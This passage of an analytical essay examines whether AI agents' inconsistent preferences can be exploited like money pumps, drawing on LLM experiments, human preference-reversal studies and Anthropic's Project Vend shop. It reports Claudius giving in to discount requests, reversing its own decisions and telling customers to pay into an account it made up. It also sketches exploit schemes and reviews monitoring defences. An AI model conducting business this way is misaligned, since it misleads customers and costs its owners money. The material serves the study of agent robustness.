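| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answers for A alone and B alone are 30% and 40%, both from the first row. For "A or B", the other two rows both give 30%, and together they outweigh the first. The model will therefore pay $30 for a $100 bet on A and $40 for a $100 bet on B, and sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40 whatever happens. If it had averaged the three opinions, it would have answered 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent because the first two add up to the third.

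The argument holds only if the model's probabilities for different strings of text reflect a consistent view of what the text means, and if the model is unsure enough about which ranking to follow. If it gave one ranking more than half its probability, every choice would follow that ranking and no cycle could arise. So the examples show how a cycle can happen but not how often, and Buchanan and Foster rarely found one. Goldstein also concedes that a model may avoid the problem when all the questions come up in one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers.

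*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured how inconsistent a model's forecasts were by the profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who bets on both sides of a mismatch, could guarantee by betting against them. This is more relevant to an exploiter than a count of errors, in which a violation of one percentage point would weigh the same as a violation of 40. But the profit is hypothetical unless the forecaster will bet at the odds it states.

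### Random error and predictable flaws

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to separate random error from systematic error. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so one answer may be too high and the next too low. Averaging many answers removes most of this random error. The remaining discrepancy recurs whenever someone asks the question, so an exploiter can plan around it.

In the flight questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the smallest misfit of the six models, meaning its answers were the closest to being consistent, but 72% of its direct comparisons differed by more than chance would explain. The figure was only 28% for Qwen 3.6 27B, which had the largest misfit. An exploiter could therefore be more confident about which way Gemini's answers were wrong than about Qwen's.

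The distinction matters for a theory that seems to contradict Yudkowsky's. In a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He asked people with scientific training to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings are people's impressions, which may partly reflect how many different things an intelligent agent does.

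Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), a team from Anthropic's research programme that included Sohl-Dickstein, turned the idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They put the same task to a model repeatedly and divided its error into bias, the part that recurs every time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In the simplest form,

error = bias² + variance

and their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. They found that this share grew as models spent longer reasoning or acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several settings larger models scored as more incoherent than smaller ones.

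This measure of incoherence doesn't show how easy a model is to exploit. The taxi passenger makes the same three choices on every trip, with no variance, and would score as perfectly coherent. So would the agent that loses $29 a round on items A and B. A model that makes a different mistake each time would score as highly incoherent, but an exploiter wouldn't know which offer to make.

The score can also rise while a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, and a larger model has 1 and 2. The larger model has less of both kinds of error, but variance accounts for 67% of its error instead of 50%. This weakens the case for calling capable models a mess, but their remaining failures could still be either erratic or systematic.

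Random error isn't entirely safe, because an exploiter who can repeat an offer may just wait for a mistake. If the model accepts a bad deal with probability *e* each time, the chance that it accepts at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A model that wrongly accepts an offer 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 identical offers. An outsider can exploit this by repeating the offer, provided the outsider loses nothing when the agent refuses and the agent can't undo the deal. A rule that makes the agent's first refusal final would prevent this.

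Casper tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on the dilemmas from his paper. In a forum post, *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*, he reports that the model fell for XOR blackmail and the two-envelope puzzle, and gave the halfer's answer in a version of Sleeping Beauty. But it took him a handful of tries to get a wrong answer to Newcomb's problem. In a version where both boxes are transparent, the model answered correctly twice before getting it wrong.

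A commenter asked how Casper knew that GPT-4 had fallen for a dilemma rather than just written the most likely text. Casper agreed that GPT-4 was probably better understood as a predictor than as an agent. Another commenter thought the difference would not matter if the text controlled a robot, because the robot would do the wrong thing either way. That seems right, but GPT-4 controlled nothing in Casper's informal trial, so the trial shows only that the model could give exploitable answers.

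Errors can also look random when they aren't. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline between one and five years away. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time. It was choosing largely by the position of the options, so somebody who set their order could predict most of its mistakes, even though they would look random to somebody who didn't know the order.

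### Which inconsistencies shrink as models improve?

Plain mistakes do seem to become rarer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the deadline problem to 30 models, and only leading commercial ones chose the deliverable option at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models in that group used a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines, so a model with a near-perfect score can still have a flaw just outside the tested range.

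Larger models also seem to have fewer cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found this when they asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and they found that larger models came closer to maximising a single utility function. However, like Buchanan and Foster, they combined answers from both orders of each pair, which can make a model look more coherent than it would to someone who controls how the options are presented.

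Buchanan and Foster's scores allow a comparison between smaller and larger models from the same developer. In the table, 8B means 8 billion parameters.

| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Stable odds when an inferior option joins the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
| GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |
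| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 and 1.000 | 0.498 and 0.503 |

In every pair, the larger model is at least as transitive as the smaller one. But in three of the four pairs, an inferior option changes the larger model's odds more. This may be partly because the larger models have stronger preferences, so their odds can change more without changing their choices. The effect of order on actual choices shows no clear trend with model size. When portfolios were nearly equal in value, position decided 38% of choices for the smaller Llama model and 59% for the larger one, but 53% for the smaller Qwen model and 39% for the larger one.

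The price study supports the same conclusion. The three leading commercial models missed by 19% to 20% of the price on hotels, compared with 23% to 45% for the three open models. Yet between 77% and 85% of the commercial models' direct comparisons differed by more than chance would explain, and Claude Opus 4.8 had more clear reversals than any of the other five models. As a model's answers become steadier, an outsider can more easily measure and rely on any fixed discrepancy that remains.

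These results fit Yudkowsky's argument about visible losses. Developers can see a cycle or a missed deadline, but a tendency to pick the first of two nearly equal options does almost no harm in ordinary use.

Targeted training can remove much of this inconsistency. Buchanan and Foster retrained the smaller Llama model to follow a chosen attitude to risk, and penalised it for responding to the order of the options or to an added inferior option. The retrained model treated identical portfolios almost equally, scoring 0.99 on that test, up from 0.84. But in one of the two retrained versions, the added option shifted the odds between the original options more than before, and transitivity fell from 0.994 to 0.958, with preference cycles in five of 120 sets of three options. A developer who fixes one inconsistency therefore needs to test for the others again.

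## Has this kind of exploitation been carried out on people or AI agents?

Psychologists and economists have exploited people's inconsistent answers by trading with them, mostly with volunteers who chose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. A model that gives inconsistent answers in a test loses nothing until someone exploits them in the same way.

### One round with a college student

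Lichtenstein and Slovic, the psychologists who first reported this pattern, gave a male college student two bets to compare, with winnings in points.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/36 to win 1,600 | 25/36 to lose 150 | +385 |
| B | 35/36 to win 400 | 1/36 to lose 100 | +386 |

He chose bet B over bet A all three times he compared them. But when he had to put a price on each bet, he gave B 400 points every time and A between 500 and 650. Researchers call it a preference reversal when someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other.

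In an interview after the experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein proposed three trades to a participant based on his answers, including his latest price of 550 points for A.

1. He pays her 550 points for A.
2. He swaps A for B.
3. He sells B back to her for 401 points, one more than his own price for it.

He finished the round with no bet and 149 fewer points. After the second trade he remarked that he was losing money, but it was too late for that to help him. He still agreed to the third trade, which was sensible by then because B can never pay more than 400 points.

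Lichtenstein then asked whether he wanted to change any of his answers. He could have cut his price for A to 399 points or less, or chosen A over B. He said he would cut the price only to make himself look rational, and would still be happier playing B. He thought he might change something but hadn't decided what by the end of the interview. He had noticed the loss immediately and would presumably have refused a second round, but his answers were no more consistent than before.

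### Are reversals habits or slips?

The student gave much the same answers three times, so an exploiter can plan around his reversal. Other people's reversals might be random mistakes, like some of a language model's errors. In *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013) examined whether random error could explain the results of these experiments.

The experiments usually pair a safer bet that has a high chance of a small prize with a riskier bet that has a low chance of a large one. An experiment that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971 produced 1,038 observations.

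| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 88 | 441 |
| Chose the riskier bet | 32 | 477 |

People's choices conflicted with the prices they set 46% of the time, nearly always in the same direction. When people chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. So an exploiter who knew only that someone had chosen the safer bet could correctly guess which way to run the loop five times out of six.

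To test whether slips could produce this table, suppose that a share *q* of people really prefer the safer bet, and that everyone sometimes makes independent mistakes, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the shares of observations in the four cells, reading across each row in turn, then

q(1 − q) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

For the 1971 data, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But *q*(1 − *q*) can't be more than 0.25, its value when half of people prefer each bet. No combination of preferences and mistakes fits the data, so at least some of these reversals were systematic.

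The results change when experimenters play out the bets and pay the winnings. In one such experiment, published by Grether and Plott in 1979, 35% of the answers still conflicted, but this time the equation has a solution, in which about 12% of people prefer the safer bet and everyone chooses the wrong bet 32% of the time and misprices the bets 8% of the time. If that is right, most people who chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one had chosen by mistake. About two in three of them would refuse if an exploiter sold them the riskier bet and then offered to swap it for the safer one.

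Real payments only slightly reduce the number of preference reversals. Berg and colleagues pooled earlier studies and report a reversal rate of 41% for hypothetical bets and 36% for bets with real payments. The rate fell to 16% when experimenters used a lottery procedure that gave people a reason to avoid risk, but was 37% when the procedure gave them a reason to seek risk.

### What people learn from losing

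By 1985, when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, economists were writing about trading against people with preference reversals. Chu and Chu (1990) made people lose money through their reversals in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) describe how this worked in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Anyone whose choices and prices disagreed had to make the cycle of trades their answers implied, and lost money each time.

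People quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided the trap when the experimenters gave them new pairs of bets. This is strong evidence that people learn from this kind of loss, but weaker evidence that they would fall for the trap in ordinary life, because the trades were compulsory and someone who could walk away might do so before the first round was over.

In later experiments, people who had lost money on one set of bets also became more consistent about purely hypothetical ones, including gambles whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did this mostly by lowering their prices for the riskier bet, the revision that Lichtenstein's student had resisted. In another experiment, working through hypothetical examples of money pumps had the same effect, without anyone losing money.

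But people may have learned that long shots are overrated, rather than learned to be consistent. That cruder lesson would also prevent this particular loss. The same training lowered the prices they put on other long-shot lotteries, which involved no choice and couldn't have been used to exploit them.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that people learn the same lesson in everyday markets, because shops don't usually lead customers through a series of trades that leaves them with their original goods minus a fee. They ran repeated markets without any such scheme to see which inconsistencies faded with experience. Losing money on a mistake might teach people to avoid it, but only some mistakes lose money. Suppose a buyer who values a mug at $5 bids $7 in an auction where all the winners pay the same price. If the price is $6, the buyer pays a dollar too much and has a reason to bid less next time.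 If the price is $4 or $8, the mistake costs nothing, because the buyer either gets the mug for less than $5 or doesn't buy it.

With repetition, the gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank, but their preference reversals did not. The gap is mostly harmless, whereas an exploiter can use the reversals, as Lichtenstein did. This fits the weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which losses remove a flaw only after somebody has suffered them.

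An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether did find fewer reversals after several rounds of auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that people were partly copying the prices they had just seen. The market price in those auctions was lower than most sellers' asking prices, so copying it would pull asking prices down, especially for the riskier bet, whose value is harder to judge. Loomes and colleagues also cite a study in which sports-card dealers made a kind of dominated choice despite their professional experience.

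### How much could someone take from a shopper?

Outside the laboratory, *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum) looks for exploitable inconsistencies in two years of supermarket receipts. The receipts cover food purchases by 494 households in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods.

Suppose a household buys coffee and tea in two different months.

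| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What the household buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | $5 | $4 | 6 coffees, 4 teas | $46 | $44 |
| Second month | $4 | $5 | 4 coffees, 6 teas | $46 | $44 |

In the first month, the household could have had the second basket and kept $2, so it seems to prefer the first. In the second month, its choice implies the opposite. An imaginary trader who bought each basket at the other month's prices and sold it to the household at the current ones would make $2 a month. Echenique and colleagues express this profit as a share of what the household spends. If *p*·*x* is the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*, the share for two months is

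[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

which here is (2 + 2) / 92, or about 4%.

Of the 494 households, 396 made inconsistent purchases. But the inconsistencies were small, around 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly bill of $213. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households tended to have larger inconsistencies.

Even the 6% may partly reflect errors in the price data. The researchers used shelf prices, but some customers had coupons. When they tested whether price errors of that size could explain the results, they couldn't rule out that explanation for a single household. They acknowledge that the test is biased towards this conclusion, but they had to assume errors only a fifth as large before the test rejected the explanation in even 5% of cases.

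A household could also have good reasons for buying more tea when tea was expensive, such as visitors who didn't drink coffee. And consistency on this test isn't a sign of wisdom. When simulated households divided their budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 failed on average. Someone who spends a fixed amount on tea buys less of it when the price goes up, even if they chose that amount at random.

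No trader took money from these households, and doing so would have been difficult because the trader would have to buy food at one month's prices and sell it at another's. Anyone who could do that could also profit from perfectly consistent customers, by stocking up on food before its price rose. The percentage is therefore better as a measure of inconsistency than as a forecast of what a trader could earn. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends this use and explains how different kinds of money pump correspond to different definitions of maximising utility.

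An exploiter needs only one profitable cycle, and checking pairs of months was enough to identify 395 of the 396 inconsistent households. Calculating the average over all cycles is impractical for large datasets, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in a comment on the paper. With 26 periods there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles.

*Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a forum discussion, suggests several reasons why such schemes seem rare. The gain from each trade may be too small to bother with, which fits the supermarket figures. People may also recognise this type of trick and refuse to take part. Loomes and colleagues think that something like this protects most people from confidence tricksters, who are the main users of obvious money pumps in real life. In their view, people avoid losses by following simple rules, such as ignoring strangers with offers, rather than by having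 consistent preferences. The forum discussion also suggests that money pumps are common but take time, attention or affection instead of money, a possibility that supermarket receipts can't test.

### Would the victim stop after a round or two?

People often object that nobody could exploit them for long, because they would notice and stop. The experiments support this. Lichtenstein's student noticed during the first round, and Chu and Chu's subjects soon changed their answers.

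The usual reply is that the victim may face many exploiters, each of whom profits from one round of trades and leaves. The losses could add up over several years without any single trader becoming suspicious. If different sellers together took $12.80 from a household every four weeks, the household would lose about $330 over two years, but no single loss would be large enough to make it change how it shops.

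Dividing the work creates a problem for the exploiters, though. One exploiter who runs many rounds pays the cost of finding the flaw, *F*, only once. If *M* exploiters each have to find it for themselves and can run only one round, they make a total of

M × (e − c − F)

where *e* is what the victim pays in a round and *c* is what the round costs to run. The taxi driver, for example, keeps $15 from each full circuit after costs. If learning the passenger's preferences costs $20, a driver who gets two circuits makes a profit, while a driver who gets only one loses $5. But if 100 drivers share what one of them has learned, they make $1,480 between them. The reply therefore works best when the flaw is cheap to find or the exploiters cooperate.

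It also assumes that the victim won't apply the lesson from one exploiter to the next. Chu and Chu's subjects applied it to new bets, although those bets were similar and the losses happened within minutes. A victim can protect itself more reliably by tracking its total losses across everyone it trades with, since many small losses add up to a noticeable amount.

An AI agent that remembers nothing between sessions has neither defence. It may notice the loop as quickly as the student did, refuse to continue, and then agree to the same first round in the next session. One exploiter can therefore find the flaw once and use it in many sessions. If developers run thousands of copies of the agent, the exploiter can also take a round from each copy before any of them can warn the others.

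The agent's owner, however, can check the accounts for losses that didn't show up in any single session, and then have the agent refuse that kind of trade everywhere. This works only if the agent acts on what it's told. One AI shopkeeper could keep notes and discuss its mistakes, but it was making them again within days.

### An AI shopkeeper gives things away

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for it to read at once.

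The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into giving them discount codes, and many other customers then used those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The shop's value fell most sharply after Claudius bought many metal cubes that were then to be sold for less than it had paid.

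One employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25% staff discount when about 99% of its customers were staff. With that discount, the shop had to price an item at least a third above cost to break even. Claudius agreed that the employee had a good point and, after more discussion, announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This was close to the situation in which many exploiters take one round each. No employee had to trick Claudius repeatedly, because each could ask for one concession, and one customer's discount gave the next customer grounds to ask for one too. But the shop also lost money when no one was exploiting it. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

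### Did newer models lose less?

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop became much better at ordinary business and largely stopped having weeks with a loss, even as it expanded to New York and London.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the newer models. Claudius also had better instructions, a system for tracking customers, an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making it follow a procedure of researching prices and delivery times before answering a request. Many customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. To separate these effects, someone would have to run the old and new models with the same tools and customers.

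Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an AI agent named Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so some of the money was lost that way instead. It denied more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots; a second agent gives little protection if the same arguments persuade both.

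The two agents also wasted effort talking to each other. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Nobody intended this to harm the shop, and firmer instructions eventually stopped it. But an outsider who could start such a conversation deliberately would make the owner pay for the computing, even without taking anything from the shop.

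Employees kept finding new ways to trick Claudius. One claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted on a name for the manager, and Claudius then announced that a staff member had been elected chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop, and they also found ways to get free things. The newer models were better at honest trade, but people who set out to fool them still could. These were 2025 models, so the results don't show how well their replacements would do.

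### How many of these cases were money pumps?

| Case | What the outsider did | Main cause | Money pump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic's student | Led him through three trades | Inconsistent preferences | Yes, for one round and in points |
| Chu and Chu's subjects | Made them trade on their own answers | Inconsistent preferences | Yes, but the trades were compulsory |
| Supermarket shoppers | Nothing | Inconsistent purchases | No, the researchers only calculated the possible profit |
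| Discounts and free items | Asked for them | Excessive compliance | No |
| Metal cubes | Ordered them at the quoted price | Prices set without research | No |
| Gold bars | Tried to buy below the market price | Possible ignorance of the price | No |
| The "elected" chief executive | Claimed votes without evidence | False information | No |

None of the losses in Project Vend came from a money pump, and none of these episodes depended on malicious instructions hidden in something Claudius read. Claudius also resisted some manipulation in the first phase, when it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

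Customers came closest to exploiting an inconsistency when they asked for discounts. Claudius decided to stop giving discounts when it discussed the shop's finances, but went back to giving them when customers asked. Its decisions seem to have depended on whether it was looking at the accounts or talking to a customer, and each customer could choose which conversation to have. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice, which suggests that Claudius simply cared more about pleasing customers than about making money. In that case, giving away a tungsten cube would have been a reasonable way to gain goodwill, and only the shop's owner would have lost. But that preference alone would not explain why Claudius also decided to stop the discounts.

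An exploiter could in principle turn that into a loop, for instance if the shop refunded purchases at more than the customer had paid. The shop would then lose money each time, like Grace's agent, which sold apples for $1 and bought them for $2. The employees didn't need a loop, because Claudius often gave them what they wanted when they asked.

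## How could exploitation lead to a catastrophe, and what would prevent it?

A money pump does not cause a catastrophe by itself. When Claudius gave away a tungsten cube, the shop's owners were slightly poorer and the shop stayed open. People who lose money this way can usually earn more, sue whoever took it or stop trading. A catastrophe here means large-scale harm that nobody can undo, such as thousands of deaths, so a money pump could cause one only if something turned a recoverable loss into that kind of harm.

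### Draining an agent that guards something vital

Suppose an AI agent has $100,000 to keep a hospital's generators fuelled, and needs at least $20,000 of it to get the hospital through a long power cut. If an exploiter takes more than $80,000, patients could die in a long power cut that begins before anyone tops up the account.

How fast could the money go? Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, derive a limit for one kind of flaw, in which a model's current predictions conflict with those it expects to make after seeing new data. For example, the agent might give a fuel shortage a 40% chance today, although it expects tomorrow's estimate to be 50% on average. An exploiter can turn this gap into a Dutch book. If *D* is the size of the gap (0.1 here) and the agent never bets more than it could pay, the largest share of its wealth that the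 exploiter can be certain of taking is

D / (1 + D) = 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 9%

Even the largest possible gap, *D* = 1, gives a share of only half, so one set of bets can't empty the account. But if the exploiter can repeat the scheme with whatever is left, the agent's money after *k* rounds is

$100,000 / (1 + D)ᵏ

With a gap of 0.1, this falls below $20,000 after 17 rounds. The exploiter only has to finish before the winter storms and doesn't need to cause a power cut.

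*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats running out of resources as a catastrophe an agent can't recover from. It also warns that an agent and the people it works for can have different incentives when their resource limits differ. For example, an agent that shuts down when its account reaches zero might gamble recklessly with its last few hundred dollars, because its owner would have to pay any debts. Even a coherent agent could do this after someone had taken most of its money.

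### Leading an agent to something it cannot undo

Suppose another agent decides which laboratories may receive samples of a dangerous virus. It rates their security out of 100 and treats a difference of one point as too small to matter. A laboratory rated 95 gets permission, then asks to transfer it to a partner rated 94. The partner asks to transfer it to a laboratory rated 93, and so on. After 60 transfers, the permission belongs to a laboratory rated 35, which the agent would have refused outright.

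This is the same trick as the hundred cups of coffee, but it costs the agent no money, so nothing unusual would appear in the accounts. Anyone who notices can cancel the permission, but only until the sample leaves the building. After that, the agent gets no chance to learn from its mistake.

### The same flaw in thousands of copies

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work on its main internal platform at any one time, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Imagine a company with that many trading agents, all with the same flaw. If each agent loses 3 cents a round and an exploiter completes 100 rounds an hour with each of them, the company loses

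30,000 × 100 × $0.03 = $90,000 an hour

No single agent loses more than $3 an hour, so someone who checked them one at a time might not notice.

The company could still recover from this. The total would show up in its accounts, and it could switch off and repair all the agents at once. The trades would also be easy to notice. Anthropic's agents made a little over a billion decisions that month, or about 45 per agent per hour if they ran around the clock, so an agent making 100 trades an hour would be more than twice as busy as the average agent.

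*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, uses the 2010 Flash Crash as a case study. American share prices plunged within minutes and mostly recovered the same afternoon, so a very large, sudden financial loss isn't always permanent.

The danger is greater when copies of an agent act as backups for one another. Suppose three agents monitor the same dam, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, all three fail together about once in a million days. But if they share a flaw that an exploiter can trigger, all three can fail on the day the exploiter chooses. Similarly, patients can move to another hospital if one hospital's generator agent runs out of money, but not if every hospital in the region relies on a copy of that agent.

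### A harmful AI that takes from weaker ones

*Agency and Coherence*, a forum post that its author labels "spitballing", describes an imagined population of simple creatures that copy themselves and have random reflexes. Creatures whose reflexes work together get what they need more reliably than incoherent ones, which keep undoing their own work, so the coherent creatures leave more copies. In lifeless surroundings, the incoherent creatures fall into traps only by chance. Once coherent creatures are common, they search for flaws in the incoherent ones, which become "pools of resources for coherent agents to exploit".

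If one of the coherent agents is an AI with harmful aims, the catastrophe comes from what it does with its gains. At $90,000 an hour, it would collect about $65 million in 30 days, which it could spend on computing power or on paying people to help it. Even if all the companies it took the money from survived the losses, they might still suffer from what it did next.

A commenter on the post doubted that coherent agents would always come out ahead. Suppose one agent never makes a mistake, while another makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but takes 1% less time per step. The faster agent has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake, so it will win most races of up to 68 steps. The commenter conceded that this calculation no longer applies once a coherent agent can exploit the other one.

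Exploitation on this scale would also attract competition from other traders, who could offer the weaker agents better prices, and it would give the agents' owners a reason to repair them. But the post points out that developers usually train each model on its own, which puts less pressure on it to become coherent than training against skilled opponents would. A model might therefore not face a serious exploiter until after its release.

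### Five conditions

A catastrophe of any of these kinds requires five things to go wrong, and an owner can try to prevent each of them.

| What has to be true | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The agent has an exploitable flaw | Repair |
| Someone knows how to use the flaw | Secrecy, or making the agent's choices less predictable |
| That person can make offers to the agent | Limits on whom the agent deals with |
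| The scheme goes unnoticed for long enough | Spending caps and loop detection |
| The scheme affects something irreversible | Human approval |

If we estimate how likely each condition is when the earlier ones hold, the chance of a catastrophe is the product of the five numbers. With invented figures, this might be

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00027

or about one in 3,700. Making any of the conditions ten times less likely makes the catastrophe ten times less likely, so it makes sense to start with whichever is cheapest to change.

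The last figure, 0.01, is easy to underestimate because an exploiter who wants a catastrophe will look for an agent doing work where a mistake would be irreversible. Perhaps only one agent in 100 does such work, but if the exploiter is sure to find one, the figure becomes 1 and the overall chance rises to 2.7%.

### Repairing or hiding the flaw

Developers have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Reason and colleagues offer a test that needs only the model itself. They draw a possible observation from the model's own predictions, let the model update as though the observation were real, and repeat this many times. In a coherent model, the updated predictions average to the original one. Their "incoherence ratio" compares any systematic shift with how much the updates vary from one draw to the next. A high ratio therefore points to the kind of error that an exploiter can predict and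 use, whereas the score in *The Hot Mess of AI* rises with random error.

The test can take a lot of computation, because every draw requires another update. It also covers only the questions and situations the developers try, and Reason and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't prove that the possible loss is small. They treat incoherence only as a warning. In their experiments, it often changed which data a model chose to collect, but the resulting loss depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

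An exploiter with a copy of the model can run the same test and look for a question that the developers missed. KataGo's repairs failed in a similar way, when a program trained on old rings lost to new ones. A simple rule such as Thornley's protects more broadly because it works whatever the goods are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also accepts it as a defence for agents with gaps in their preferences.

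Keeping a model's code private and limiting the number of test offers make a flaw harder to find. But these measures also shut out researchers who might have reported it, and an exploiter may be able to practise on a similar public system.

An agent can also make itself less predictable by refusing some acceptable offers at random, but this protects it only if each refusal is final. If it refuses 20% of such offers, an exploiter has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of completing a three-step loop without a refusal, and about a one in 650,000 chance of completing all 60 permission transfers. An exploiter who can repeat an offer after each refusal needs only about 75 offers to complete the 60 transfers. Random refusals also make the agent turn down a fifth of its good deals.

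Developers could instead make the copies different, so that one scheme wouldn't work on all of them, but the copies may then work together less well. An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* put two language models in control of simulated cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. When one model had learned to pull over to the right and the other to the left, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two for models without this training.

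### Limits on trading partners and spending

An owner could let an agent trade only with approved partners. The hospital's agent might buy fuel only from three known suppliers, which would stop a stranger from making it offers. But it would miss a cheaper fourth supplier, and it might be unable to buy fuel if all three ran out during a storm.

An exploiter could get round the rule by buying one of the suppliers or bribing its staff. If the owner limits how much the agent may spend with each partner, the exploiter can set up more partners. With a limit of $100 a day per partner, 50 fake companies could take $5,000 a day, so the owner also has to limit the agent's total spending.

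The same goes for agents that share a flaw. If a scheme takes $3 an hour from each agent, a cap of $50 an hour per agent would never interrupt it, but a company-wide cap of $10,000 an hour would stop it in under seven minutes.

However, caps can also be exploited. Someone who wants the hospital to run out of fuel could use up the agent's daily allowance on useless trades, so that it can't buy fuel when the power fails. The owner could prevent this by keeping the $20,000 reserve in a separate account that the agent can use only in a power cut, though the money would sit unused the rest of the time. Neither caps nor reserves would stop the virus permission from moving between laboratories, because those transfers are free.

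Loop detection compares what the agent has now with what it had before. If the agent holds the same goods as last week but has less money, someone should find out why. This will produce false alarms, since legitimate spending, such as paying for a holiday, can also leave the goods unchanged. Loop detection can also catch free transfers if it compares the current position with the first one instead of the previous one. For example, the laboratory's rating fell only from 36 to 35 in the last step, but it was originally 95.

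An exploiter can adapt by ending each loop with slightly different goods or by spreading the steps over several copies of the agent, though this may reduce his profit. The survey describes research on spoofing, in which traders place misleading orders to move a market price. In that research, spoofers could adapt to evade improving detectors, but their tactics became less effective as they adapted.

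Anthropic already monitors its agents on a large scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor checks every action on the platform before Anthropic's agents carry it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system examines what the agents have already done, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. This would include a scheme that took a few cents from each of many copies, but the published results don't show whether either system would catch one.

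### Human approval

If a person had to approve every irreversible step, they might have stopped the virus sample from leaving. But people can check only a tiny share of what agents do. Mint reports that Anthropic's second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automatic review, and that about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a human.

Suppose a company's agents make a billion decisions a month, one in 10,000 needs human approval, and each approval takes six minutes. That is 100,000 approvals and 10,000 hours of work a month, enough for about 60 full-time staff. The company therefore has to choose carefully which steps count as irreversible. The agents also have to wait for an answer, and in an emergency that delay could be dangerous.

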